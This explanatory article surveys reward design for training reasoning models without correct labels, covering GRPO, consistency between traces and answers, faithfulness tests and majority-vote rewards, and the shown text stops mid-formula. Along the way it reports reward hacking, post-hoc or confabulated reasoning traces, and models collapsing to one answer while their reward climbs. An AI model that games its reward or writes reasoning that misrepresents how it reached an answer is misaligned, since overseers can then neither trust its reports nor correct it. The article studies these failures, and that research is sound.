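# Rewarding consistency between a model's answer and its reasoning, without correct labels

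## How models are trained to reason, and what a correct label does

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers now commonly train these models to write out their reasoning, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. Much of this training is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts, each attempt gets a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The reward usually depends on whether the final answer matches a stored correct answer, and ignores the trace. Some researchers have proposed a different reward, based on whether the model's answer agrees with its own trace. A program can compute this reward without a correct answer.

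*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is the best-known example of the usual method. DeepSeek used a short template to instruct the model to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. The reward gave equal weight to following this format and to accuracy. For maths problems, a program compared the final result, which the model put in a marked box, with the stored correct answer. For programming problems, a compiler ran the code against test cases. DeepSeek did not constrain the content of the reasoning. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its reasoning grew steadily longer.

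The label, or ground truth, is the stored correct answer. An outcome reward depends only on whether the model's final answer matches the label. Training with this kind of reward is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

Even with a correct label, checking an answer takes some care. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls answer matching in maths "simple but brittle", because a model may solve a problem but write the result in an unexpected form. *PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested checkers on university-level science and engineering solutions chosen because they were hard to judge. A rule-based checker agreed with human experts about the final answer in 68% of cases, while the best language-model checkers agreed in just under 92%.

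### From eight samples to one update

A reward changes nothing in a model until an algorithm converts it into an adjustment of the model's parameters. DeepSeek's algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), comes from an earlier paper by the company, *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each training question the model generates a group of responses, with some randomness so that they differ. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per question and *DeepSeek-R1* used 16. The reward function scores each response, and the algorithm then works out an advantage for each, which is its reward relative to the rest of the group:

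Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

Here rᵢ is the reward of response i, n is the number of responses in the group, and std is the standard deviation. The update raises the probability of a response's tokens if its advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. The full algorithm also limits how much a single update can gain by shifting the probabilities, and penalises the model for drifting far from a reference copy of itself.

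Suppose a model is asked how many pencils a teacher has after buying four packs of three and getting a fifth pack free. The label is 15. The model writes eight responses, of which three end in 15 and five leave out the free pack and end in 12. The outcome reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, so the mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625), or about 0.484. Each correct response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484, about +1.29, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484, about −0.77. The update makes the model somewhat more likely to answer 15.

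Because the advantage is relative, the algorithm learns only from differences within the group. If all eight responses had ended in 15, or all eight in 12, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question. *RePO* (2025) points out this limitation for questions that are too easy or too hard. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to rare outcomes. If only one of the eight responses had been correct, its advantage would have been about +2.65.

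The label is used in this calculation only to decide which responses get a reward of 1. If the answer key wrongly listed 12, the same arithmetic would train the model towards 12.

The reward does not depend on the trace, but the update still changes the trace. In the outcome version of GRPO, every token of a response receives the same advantage, so each line of working in a response that ends in 15 gets +1.29, whether or not it helped. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes this kind of signal as sparse because the reward is zero at every token until the last, which makes it hard to assign credit to particular steps.

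### Right answers from wrong or contradictory working

The three responses that end in 15 might reach that answer in different ways. One might multiply five packs by three. Another might multiply four by three, state a total of 12, and then answer 15, contradicting its own trace. The third might add the numbers in the question (four, three and five) and get 15 by mistake. Researchers call this a lucky guess, meaning a right answer with a flawed derivation. All three responses receive the same outcome reward.

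Such contradictions occur in training. In *GRPO-CARE*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that takes video and text, to choose the next action in videos of everyday tasks. With an outcome reward, accuracy on familiar kinds of scene rose from 38.4% to 52.3%, but the trace and the answer agreed only 57.9% of the time. In one case, the model proposed moving a ball to the golf tee in its trace, then answered that the next action was to hit the ball with the club. Chen and colleagues attribute the mismatch partly to the reward, which reinforces shortcuts to the right option, and partly to the penalty for drifting from the reference copy, which they think constrains the long trace more than the short answer. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning For Multi-modal Large Langauge Models* (2025) reports that GRPO can also make the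 trace and answer disagree on other multimodal multiple-choice questions.

How common lucky guesses are depends heavily on the kind of question. In the *PRIME* study, 18 subject experts read the solutions, and 16.98% of the responses had a correct answer with a flawed derivation. This rate is probably not typical, because the benchmark kept only responses on which a checking model, asked eight times, gave conflicting verdicts, which selects for subtle errors. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the problem to be very rare on MATH-500, a standard set of maths problems with open answers. It was much more common when models had to choose the better of two texts and explain the choice. Among correct choices, the explanation was unsound in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a smaller open model. Flawed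 reasoning seldom leads to the exact number that solves an equation, but it quite often leads to the better of two options. Some developers therefore drop multiple-choice questions from maths training or rewrite them so that the model has to supply the answer.

Outcome rewards can still favour correct reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proved that GRPO favours correct traces on average under two assumptions. The group of sampled answers must be large and include both right and wrong ones, and a correct trace must be more likely than a flawed one to end in the right answer. If these probabilities are α for a correct trace and β for a flawed one, p is the share of traces that are correct, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, then the expected advantage is (1 − p)(α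 − β)/σ for a correct trace and −p(α − β)/σ for a flawed one. When α exceeds β, the first is positive and the second negative, so training makes correct traces more likely on average.

The formula also shows why two-option questions are a problem. Suppose half the traces are correct and a correct trace always gives the right answer. If flawed traces never reach the right answer, a correct trace has an expected advantage of 1.0. If they reach it half the time, that advantage falls to 0.58. The formula describes only averages, and an individual flawed trace that reaches the right answer by luck still earns the full reward.

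Wen and colleagues saw the effect when they trained a model with 32 billion parameters. The share of correct answers that rested on sound reasoning rose throughout training, according to a second model that judged the traces. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of those responses still contained flawed reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) show in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* that accuracy can rise on some tasks while the trace has almost no influence on the answer.

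One remedy is to keep the label and also check the working. In the *PRIME* experiments, a checking model gave the reward only if the answer matched the label and the derivation supported the answer. This raised the trained model's accuracy on three competition-level maths sets by 7 to 9 percentage points compared with checking answers alone. Another remedy is to score every step of the trace, which *DeepSeekMath* found more effective than scoring the outcome. However, scoring steps normally requires more human judgements, and harder ones. *DeepSeekMath* reports that about 20% of annotations are wrong in PRM800K, a well-known collection of step-by-step judgements by trained annotators.

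### Why designers want to train without labels

The most common reason for training without correct labels is the work of producing them. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *TTRL* that labelling at scale becomes "increasingly impractical" as tasks grow in number and difficulty, while new questions keep arriving without answers. Existing answers can also need checking. *PRIME* started with more than seven million textbook and examination problems, ran three leading commercial models on them, and discarded every problem whose stored answer none of the models could reproduce.

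More money cannot always buy correct labels. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points to new and specialised domains, where both labelled data and reliable checking programs may be missing. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) argue that once models match or surpass human experts in a subject, people will find it increasingly hard to supply reliable labels.

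One substitute for correct labels is a learned reward model, a second network trained to predict how good a response is. It needs no label for each new question. But Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that such models are often biased or poorly matched to open-ended problems. DeepSeek declined to use them for reasoning tasks because it had observed reward hacking in large training runs, where a model raises its reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. For instance, if a reward model gives slightly higher scores to long, confident-sounding solutions, the model being trained will learn over thousands of updates to produce them, whether or not they are correct. Retraining the reward model to fix each flaw takes more computing power and complicates training.

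A further worry is that a model rewarded for matching stored answers may learn to recall them instead of working them out.

The cost of labels is a weak reason to avoid them in school and competition maths, where large labelled collections already exist, yet most of the experiments are in this area. Zuo and colleagues tested their method on three maths benchmarks and one of graduate-level science questions, all with known answers. Zhang and colleagues took their training questions from an existing collection and left the labels out. This is a sensible way to test whether a substitute can match correct labels, but it is weak evidence about fields where labels are missing. Many of those fields also lack short answers that a program could extract and compare, and He and colleagues note that this rules out methods that rely on comparing answers. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) proposes a compromise,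 paying for labels only on the few questions where correcting the model's own mistaken answer would help training most.

A label-free reward is a reward that a program can compute without the correct label. Some label-free methods use an answer produced by the model itself, called a pseudo-label, in place of the correct label in an outcome reward. Other methods compute the reward without a pseudo-label. For example, *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) rewards a model only for its certainty, measured from the probabilities it gives to possible next tokens, and reports results on maths equal to those of GRPO with labels.

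Without the label, the designer has only eight traces, eight answers and the model's probabilities for each token in the pencil question, and GRPO works only if these can be used to score some responses higher than others. The designer could count answers across the group, which gives a voting reward, or reward answer-path consistency, meaning agreement between a response's final answer and its own reasoning. A consistency reward would give a low score to the response that declares a total of 12 and then answers 15, although 15 is correct, and a high score to a response that reasons to 12 and answers 12.

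## Agreement, correctness and faithfulness are different things

A reward for answer-path consistency needs a rule for deciding when an answer agrees with a trace. Researchers use at least three such rules, and a response can pass one and fail another.

### Three ways for an answer to agree with a trace

The strictest rule compares conclusions. Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, define it with a function, ANS, that extracts the conclusion explicitly stated in a piece of text. For a trace t and a final answer y:

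consistency = 1 if ANS(t) = y, and 0 otherwise

A response that ends its trace with "the total is 12" and then answers 12 scores 1, regardless of how the trace reached that conclusion. Yu and colleagues print a trace about rearranging a string of ones and zeros so that they alternate. The model counts ten swaps for each of the two patterns, then gives the minimum as −1, reasoning that both patterns need the same number. A final answer of −1 would still score 1, because it matches the trace's conclusion.

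Another rule counts the trace as agreeing with the answer if the model gives that answer a high probability after reading the question and the trace. A program can compute this without extracting a conclusion from the trace, but the probability may be high because of the question alone, or may depend mostly on the trace's last line. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave models correct worked solutions that ended with a wrong answer line. Several models of about seven billion parameters almost never gave the right answer, while a model with 32 billion parameters followed the wrong line only about 1% of the time.

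Under the broadest rule, a response is consistent if another reader, usually a second model, can get from the trace to the answer. *CORA* (2026), a paper on models that take images as well as text, calls a response consistent if the trace supports or leads to the answer. A response can fail because the trace points to a different answer or gives no real evidence for any. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) calls reasoning "perfunctory" if it is too thin to have plausibly produced the answer. The trace about swaps would fail this rule because its steps lead to ten. The rule's weakness is that a capable reader may solve the problem independently and fill in what the trace left out.

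### What agreement with a trace does not tell us

All three rules apply to one response at a time, whereas agreement between samples depends on the answers of several responses to the same question. In the pencil example, 12 is the most common answer because five of the eight responses end in it, regardless of what their traces contain. Papers use the term "self-consistency" for agreement within a response as well as between responses. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) uses it for agreement between samples. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses it for relations between a model's answers to related questions, and *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) includes agreement between an answer and its explanation.

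Correctness means that the answer matches the label. It depends on facts about the world, or at least on the answer key, so a model's answer can be fully consistent with its reasoning and still be wrong.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". They contrast this with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that sounds reasonable but had no part in producing the prediction, and would be better off with an obviously bad explanation.

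Two of Jacovi and Goldberg's recommendations apply directly to label-free rewards. They say evaluators should not ask people whether an explanation looks faithful, because people cannot see the process it is supposed to describe. They also say evaluators should not use correct labels, because a wrong prediction needs explaining as much as a right one. Finally, they argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, since any readable explanation simplifies what the model did.

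### Four responses to the pencil question

The invented responses below all answer the pencil question, for which the label is 15 and most sampled answers are 12. In the first two rows, we assume the model reached its answer through the steps it wrote.

| Response | Trace | Answer | Agrees with its trace | Agrees with most samples | Correct | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent and right | Four packs and a free one make five. 5 × 3 = 15. | 15 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
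| Consistent but wrong | Four packs of three. 4 × 3 = 12. | 12 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Right but contradictory | Four packs of three. 4 × 3 = 12. | 15 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Written afterwards | Four packs and a free one make five. 5 × 3 = 15. | 15 | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The trace in the consistent but wrong response is useful because a reader can see that the mistake came from leaving out the free pack. In the contradictory response, something that isn't in the trace produced the 15.

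A trace can agree with the answer without being faithful. In the last row, suppose the model had seen the question during training and recalled 15 before it wrote anything. The multiplication in the trace then played no part in the answer. The trace is identical to the one in the first row, so any reward computed only from the text must give both responses the same score.

Reasoning written after the model has settled on an answer can still be faithful, as Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. If the model had multiplied five by three internally before writing, the same trace would be a fair description of what it did.

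Something like the last row happens in real models. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) studied five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on questions with two possible answers. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, at the last token before the trace began. On most tasks, the probe predicted the final answer with an AUC above 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. To check that the model used what the probe had found, they shifted the activations along the probe's direction, and this often flipped the answer. After one such shift, a model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and gave the wrong answer that this false premise supported.

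Cox and colleagues call this confabulation, where the model invents a premise and the answer follows from it. In other flipped responses, the premises were true but the answer did not follow from them, which they call non-entailment. A careful outside reader could catch non-entailment by checking the logic. In confabulation the trace and answer agree, so the reader would need to know something about Messi to catch it.

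How often models settle on an answer early depends on the task. The probes in the Cox study were weakest on logical deduction, where writing out the reasoning helped accuracy most. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in much larger models. On general-knowledge questions, probes could read DeepSeek-R1's final answer from its activations long before a second model could find it in the trace. On graduate-level science questions, the probes and the second model improved at nearly the same rate as the trace went on. In Garcia's experiments, mostly on school maths, models committed to their answers early in under 5% of cases. Early commitment seems to be mainly a risk when a model can recall the answer, which makes sense because it then has little need for the working.

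The problem also affects decisions. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could sometimes predict, before a model wrote its first reasoning token, whether it would call an external tool. When they flipped the decision by changing the model's activations, the reasoning trace often justified the new choice. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared traces in which the same model gave opposite answers to the same question. Apart from what the model credited for its answer, these traces were 96% as similar as traces that led to the same answer. Only GPT-4o's reasoning reliably changed with its answer.

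### Can a faithful trace disagree with the answer?

Parcalabescu and Frank describe self-consistency as a "necessary, but not sufficient" test of faithfulness. The four responses confirm that it is not sufficient, but whether it is necessary depends on which rule is used to judge agreement.

Suppose the model writes, "Four packs of three make 12. The free pack might count as well. I am not sure, but I get 12," and then answers 15 because of its doubt about the free pack. The response scores 0 under the strictest rule because the answer doesn't match the stated conclusion. Yet the trace includes both the calculation and the doubt that overturned it, so it is a better guide to the model's reasoning than the tidy trace written afterwards, which scores 1.

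The doubtful trace lacks the final step, where the model decides to count the free pack. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) distinguishes an incomplete explanation, which leaves out something that mattered, from an unfaithful one, which does not reflect the model's reasoning. On that view, a trace can be faithful in the steps it includes and still disagree with the answer because it leaves one out. A trace that was both faithful and complete would include the last step and agree with the answer.

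Some evidence suggests that written doubt is often real. Boppana and colleagues found backtracking and sudden realisations almost only in responses where the probes also detected large shifts in the model's confidence. This link holds for whole responses, but their results were mixed on whether the written doubt and the internal shift happened at the same point. Xiong and colleagues report that abandoning the trace's conclusion can improve accuracy, particularly when the trace reaches a correct intermediate result but ends with a wrong one. A strict consistency reward would discourage the model from making that correction in its answer, unless the model also learned to write the correction into the trace.

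The model could also learn to write less. Pres and colleagues warn that training for consistency alone can favour unhelpful outputs that avoid contradiction by claiming very little. For example, a trace containing only "the answer is 12" agrees perfectly with a final answer of 12.

### Tests that cut, edit or plant text

Reading a model's reasoning trace can't show whether it is faithful, so researchers usually change something and see whether the answer changes too. Lanham and colleagues cut a model's traces short after each sentence and asked for an answer. If the model already gave the same answer as it did with the full trace, it had not needed the remaining sentences. The trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of mostly school-level science questions.

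In three other tests, they inserted a mistake into the trace and let the model continue from there, reworded the trace, or replaced it with rows of dots. Researchers still use all four tests, for example in *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026).

A model can fail these tests for good reasons. If it notices a planted mistake in an easy sum and gives the right answer anyway, the test counts it as ignoring its reasoning. A model can also pass by following reasoning it was given, even if it doesn't rely on its own. In the Cox study, deleting the trace rarely changed answers about whether a sentence contained an anachronism, so the models did not need their reasoning. But when Cox and colleagues substituted a misleading trace, every model changed more than half of its answers.

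Garcia also identified the problem that many benchmark solutions end with a line stating the answer. When he corrupted the last third of such solutions, a three-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell by 76 percentage points. After he deleted the answer line and kept the reasoning, the same corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points. An experimenter who saw only the first result might conclude that the important computation happens near the end. Garcia recommends testing the model on the question without a trace, checking where the answer appears in the text, and corrupting every part of the trace in turn.

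In a hint test, the experimenter instead adds a cue to the question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A", and looks only at cases where the model switches to the suggested answer. The trace passes if it mentions the cue. When Zaman and Srivastava ran this test on three small models, at least 80% of the traces failed in every setting.

They argue that many of these failures are omissions. When they repeatedly sampled one of the models with the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 traces mentioned the professor was close to 90%. Sampling more made little difference when the hint was hidden in metadata or marked with black squares, so omission does not explain the failures for every kind of hint. Replacing some traces that never mentioned the hint with dots changed the answer, so those traces still affected it.

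Hint tests also detect only the influences that the experimenter chose to add. A model's reasoning trace may cite the professor's hint on one question, while its trace on the next omits that the answer was memorised.

Parcalabescu and Frank ran several of these tests on the same 11 models and five tasks and got conflicting results. They conclude that the tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, and that none of them measures the model's internal process.

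### Two measures that need no label

Yu and colleagues developed two measures that a program can compute for every response during training. The first, causal importance (CIR), extends the truncation test by using the model's probabilities, so it can detect an influence too small to change the answer.

For a question q, a trace of T tokens and the model's answer y, let pₖ be the probability that the model gives to y after reading the question and only the first k tokens of the trace. The probability after the full trace is p_T. Then:

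CIR = (1/T) × Σₖ JS(Bernoulli(pₖ) ‖ Bernoulli(p_T)), for k = 1 to T

A Bernoulli distribution has two outcomes, which here are "the answer is y" and "the answer is something else". JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. It is the mean of the two distributions' Kullback-Leibler divergences from their average. It is zero when the distributions are identical and, with logarithms to base 2, at most 1.

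Suppose that in the consistent and right response, the model gives 15 a probability of 0.2 throughout the first half of the trace and 0.95 from then on. Each truncation in the first half contributes about 0.48 and each one in the second half contributes zero, so CIR is about 0.24. In the response written afterwards, the probability might be 0.95 from the first token, which makes every term zero and CIR zero. CIR can distinguish two responses with identical text because it also depends on the model's probabilities.

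A CIR of zero means that cutting the trace short does not change the probability of the answer. Yu and colleagues interpret values near zero as a sign that the answer was effectively fixed before the reasoning began. A high value means that the trace moved the probability, but CIR does not record the direction. If the probability of 15 started at 0.95, fell to 0.2 halfway through a trace supporting 12, and the model still answered 15, CIR would again be about 0.24, so the contradictory response can score as well as the sound one.

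Comparing models by divergence can also mislead. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, compared two models on science questions where a hint had changed the answer. The first model acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of its traces and the second in 54.3%, but a related divergence measure, based on hiding the whole trace from the model, ranked the second as more faithful. Jia and colleagues did not test CIR itself, but their result is a reason not to treat a higher divergence as proof of greater faithfulness.

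The second measure, sufficiency (SR), asks whether the trace makes sense without the question. A program first deletes the model's answer wherever it appears in the trace, which gives an edited trace t′. A second model, the verifier, then reads t′ twice, once with the question and once without it. Its instructions are to follow the reasoning exactly, use no outside knowledge, and reply "no answer found" if it cannot give an answer. Writing ŷ for the verifier's reply:

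SR = 1 if ŷ(q, t′) = ŷ(t′), and 0 otherwise

If the trace reads "four packs and a free one make five, 5 × 3 = 15", the program removes the 15. The verifier can still multiply five by three, so it should reply 15 with or without the question, and SR is 1. A score of 0 means that the verifier's reply changed when it was given the question, so the trace was missing something the verifier needed. An average close to zero means that a model's traces are mostly too vague to follow. One trace that Yu and colleagues collected for a small sudoku puzzle ends after stating a plan to deduce the missing numbers from the rules, without giving any numbers.

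Yu and colleagues call SR permissive because a trace can score 1 without containing every necessary step, since a capable verifier may fill in the missing steps. A trace could also score well by copying the question, so they designed a stricter version that also removes paraphrases of the question. The choice of verifier mattered little in their check, where scores from GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini had a correlation of 0.97, but both models come from the same company and may make the same mistakes.

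The formula is also permissive because it compares the verifier's two replies only with each other, never with the model's answer. The contradictory response's trace leads clearly to 12, so the verifier should reply 12 both times, giving an SR of 1 even though the model answered 15. Two replies of "no answer found" would also count as a match. Jia and colleagues describe the same loophole in general terms. They call the property that the question adds nothing once the trace is known "completeness", and note that uninformative outputs can satisfy it trivially.

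Neither formula contains a label. CIR uses the probability of whatever answer the model gave, and SR uses only the trace, the question and the verifier's replies. Both can therefore be high for the response that reaches 12 through careful reasoning.

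## Rewarding the most common answer, and how it collapses

The best-known label-free reward is a voting reward, which the model gets when its answer matches the most common one among several samples. It is based on the older observation that a model's most common answer is right more often than a single sample. Zuo and colleagues turned this reward into a training method called test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL). "Test-time" means the model trains on the questions it will be tested on, without their labels.

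Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, set out the procedure:

1. The model writes 64 responses to a question.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each response and takes the most common one as the pseudo-label.
3. The program keeps 32 of the responses and gives each a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label, and 0 otherwise.
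4. GRPO converts the rewards into advantages and updates the model.

The updated model then produces new responses, and the program takes a new vote. Nothing in these steps depends on the reasoning trace.

Liao and colleagues report that TTRL raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model from 32.7% to 73.0% on MATH-500 and from 7.7% to 15.8% on AIME 2024. Some of this improvement probably came from learning the expected output format rather than from better reasoning, which is how earlier work cited by He and colleagues explains the early gains of label-free training.

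### The pencil question, scored by vote

In the pencil example, the wrong answer, 12, wins the vote and becomes the pseudo-label. The mean reward is now 5/8 instead of 3/8, and the standard deviation stays the same.

| Answer | Responses | Advantage with the label | Advantage by vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3 | +1.29 | −1.29 |
| 12 | 5 | −0.77 | +0.77 |

Every advantage changes sign but keeps its size. The update makes the answer 12 more likely, so 12 will probably win the next vote by a larger margin. The response that states a total of 12 and then answers 15 gets the same advantage, −1.29, as the one that correctly multiplies five by three.

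This complete reversal happens because the group contains only two different answers. Suppose that on a harder question all eight responses are wrong, with one answer appearing twice and six others appearing once each. The vote wrongly rewards two responses but correctly gives the other six nothing. In *CoVerRL*, Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) use this "lucky hit" effect to explain why voting can work on difficult questions. When they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with TTRL, the vote picked the right answer only about 70% of the time, yet at first nearly 95% of the individual rewards were correct. As the model's answers became more alike, the share of correct rewards fell to about 80%.

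### One answer for every question

A model that answers "0" to everything would earn the highest possible voting reward. Every group would be unanimous, so every advantage would be zero and training would not move the model away from this behaviour.

Random sampling might occasionally produce a different response. Suppose one of eight responses to the pencil question gives the correct answer, 15, and the other seven give 0. The correct response then gets an advantage of −2.65, and the others get +0.38 each. With a label, the correct response would get +2.65. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves, for a simplified model, that a fully collapsed model stops learning and that the updates suppress small departures from the collapsed answer.

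Ye and colleagues also saw this collapse when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with a voting reward on competition maths problems. The model came to answer "1" to nearly every question. Its average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 out of a maximum of 2, which includes a point for correct formatting. Its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, about the share of questions whose correct answer is 1.

The model's reasoning sometimes stayed correct when its answers collapsed. In one example, a model trained by voting had to add the positions of a curve's two vertical asymptotes. It correctly found −2/3 and −1, added them to get −5/3, and then gave 1 as its final answer. Training with the voting reward had led the model to contradict its correct working, and a reward for answer-path consistency would have penalised that response.

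### The argument that votes sharpen the starting distribution

He et al. analyse mathematically how a voting reward changes a model's answers to one question. They start from the standard objective in this kind of training, the reward minus β times the model's divergence from a reference model. For a fixed reward r, it is known that the model that maximises this objective gives each response its probability under the reference model multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

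A voting reward is 1 for the majority answer and 0 for everything else. If the model currently gives the majority answer with probability p, the best model for that reward gives it with probability

p* = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

On the pencil question, p starts at 0.625 for the answer 12. With β = 1, chosen for easy arithmetic, one full step raises p to 0.82, a second to 0.92 and a third to 0.97. A real update makes only part of a full step, but it moves p in the same direction. Each step uses the current model as the reference, so the penalty slows the change without pulling the model back to where it began.

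The theorem assumes that the majority answer stays the same throughout training, which is plausible if the model draws many samples, and that each update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to p*. Under these conditions, the probability of the starting majority answer converges geometrically to 1. Responses that give this answer keep their original proportions relative to one another, and the probability of all other responses goes to 0. On the pencil question, every kind of trace that ends in 12 would remain, including any whose working leads to 15.

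To check the assumptions, He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of four maths problems, with 1,024 samples per vote. At the start, the most common answer to each problem made up 7% to 15% of the samples. After 50 steps, the same answer made up at least 98.5% on every problem.

The paper concludes that all rewards drawn from the model itself sharpen its starting distribution, but it proves this in full only for voting. A proof sketch extends the argument to several rewards for confidence, such as the probability of the whole response. The sketch assumes that more probable responses get higher rewards. According to the paper, self-certainty, the reward used in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, does not strictly meet this condition and needs a separate analysis.

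Neither the theorem nor the sketch covers a reward on the reasoning path, so the failures of such a reward need a separate analysis. The paper includes CoVo, the path-based reward from *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, in its list of methods, but not in its general framework or among the five rewards it tests. A reward for answer-path consistency also lacks the property that the sketch requires, because a rare response can score as well as a common one.

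### Gains first, collapse later

He and colleagues then trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 maths problems, once with a voting reward and once with labels. At first, voting matched or beat labels on three competition benchmarks. Later, the voting reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

They varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the penalty for drift and the number of samples across five label-free rewards. Performance eventually got worse under nearly every setting. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. Performance declined slowly with voting and self-certainty, while rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short outputs, and rewarding low entropy (little uncertainty about each next token) led to repetition.

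The theorem explains only part of this pattern. If the model settled on its starting majority answer to every question, its accuracy on those questions would equal that of its first majority vote, which is normally higher than the accuracy of a single sample. So the theorem alone predicts a rise and then a plateau. Accuracy can fall well below that level only if majority answers change from right to wrong, which violates the theorem's first assumption.

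Ye and colleagues offer an explanation for the fall. A model uses the same parameters for every question, so an update that makes "1" more likely on one question can make it slightly more likely on all of them. If "1" then wins more votes, further updates make it more likely still. The penalty for drift does little to stop this because it adds up over tokens, so it constrains the short answer less than the long trace, as *GRPO-CARE* also argued. When Ye and colleagues measured the two parts separately, the answer tokens drifted from the reference model much faster than the reasoning tokens.

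Larger models also collapse, but later. Rewarding the most common answer raised a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 76.3% to a peak of 79.8%, but after ten passes through the data, accuracy had fallen to 75.1%.

One proposal, by He and colleagues, is to use the time to collapse as a measurement. Their Model Collapse Step is the training step at which fewer than 1% of the voting rewards agree with the rewards that labels would give. In one fast configuration, seven models reached it between steps 14 and 195. Models that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training with labels, so a developer could use the measure to choose a base model, processing 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training runs would need. Computing the measure as defined requires labels, although He and colleagues say it doesn't.

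### Why small sets of questions are safer

Whether training collapsed depended on the size of the training set in experiments by He and colleagues, who trained the same model for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems. Training on 32 or 128 problems did not collapse, while training on 512 or more did. They repeated the runs at 32 and 512 with three random seeds and got the same result each time. After 600 steps, a model trained on 32 problems had moved about half as far from its starting point as one trained on 512. They suggest that a small set lets the model overfit to those problems without changing its general behaviour.

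Their most surprising experiment used 32 problems chosen because the majority answer was almost always wrong. The majority answer soon became wrong on all 32, yet accuracy on two other benchmarks improved. Training on the 40 problems of a single competition was also stable, which helps explain why researchers studying voting so often train models on small test sets.

Rewarding the most common answer can harm a model even when training doesn't crash. Ye and colleagues applied voting at test time to a three-billion-parameter Llama model on five maths benchmarks. Its average accuracy per sample rose from about 28% to 33%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in several attempts fell from about 46% to 37%. On AIME 2024, the share solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 23.3% to 6.7%. The model became more reliable on problems it could already solve fairly often, but lost correct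 answers it used to find occasionally.

### When wrong votes still push the right way

Zuo and colleagues reported that TTRL raised the accuracy of a model's majority vote on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 85.2%. This is hard to explain by looking at each question separately, because if training only made the model settle on its initial majority answer to each question, the accuracy of the vote could not improve.

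In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) explain this by looking at whole batches. Each question contributes a gradient, a vector that specifies how to change the model's parameters. Training adds up the gradients of all the questions in a batch and makes one update. When the vote on a question is right, its gradient is the same as it would be with a correct label. The update from votes therefore differs from the update from labels by the sum of the gradient errors on questions where the vote is wrong.

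Whether that sum matters depends on how far the errors point in the same direction. If B vectors each have length s and the average cosine between pairs of them is ρ, then the length of their sum is

√(B·s²·(1 + (B − 1)ρ))

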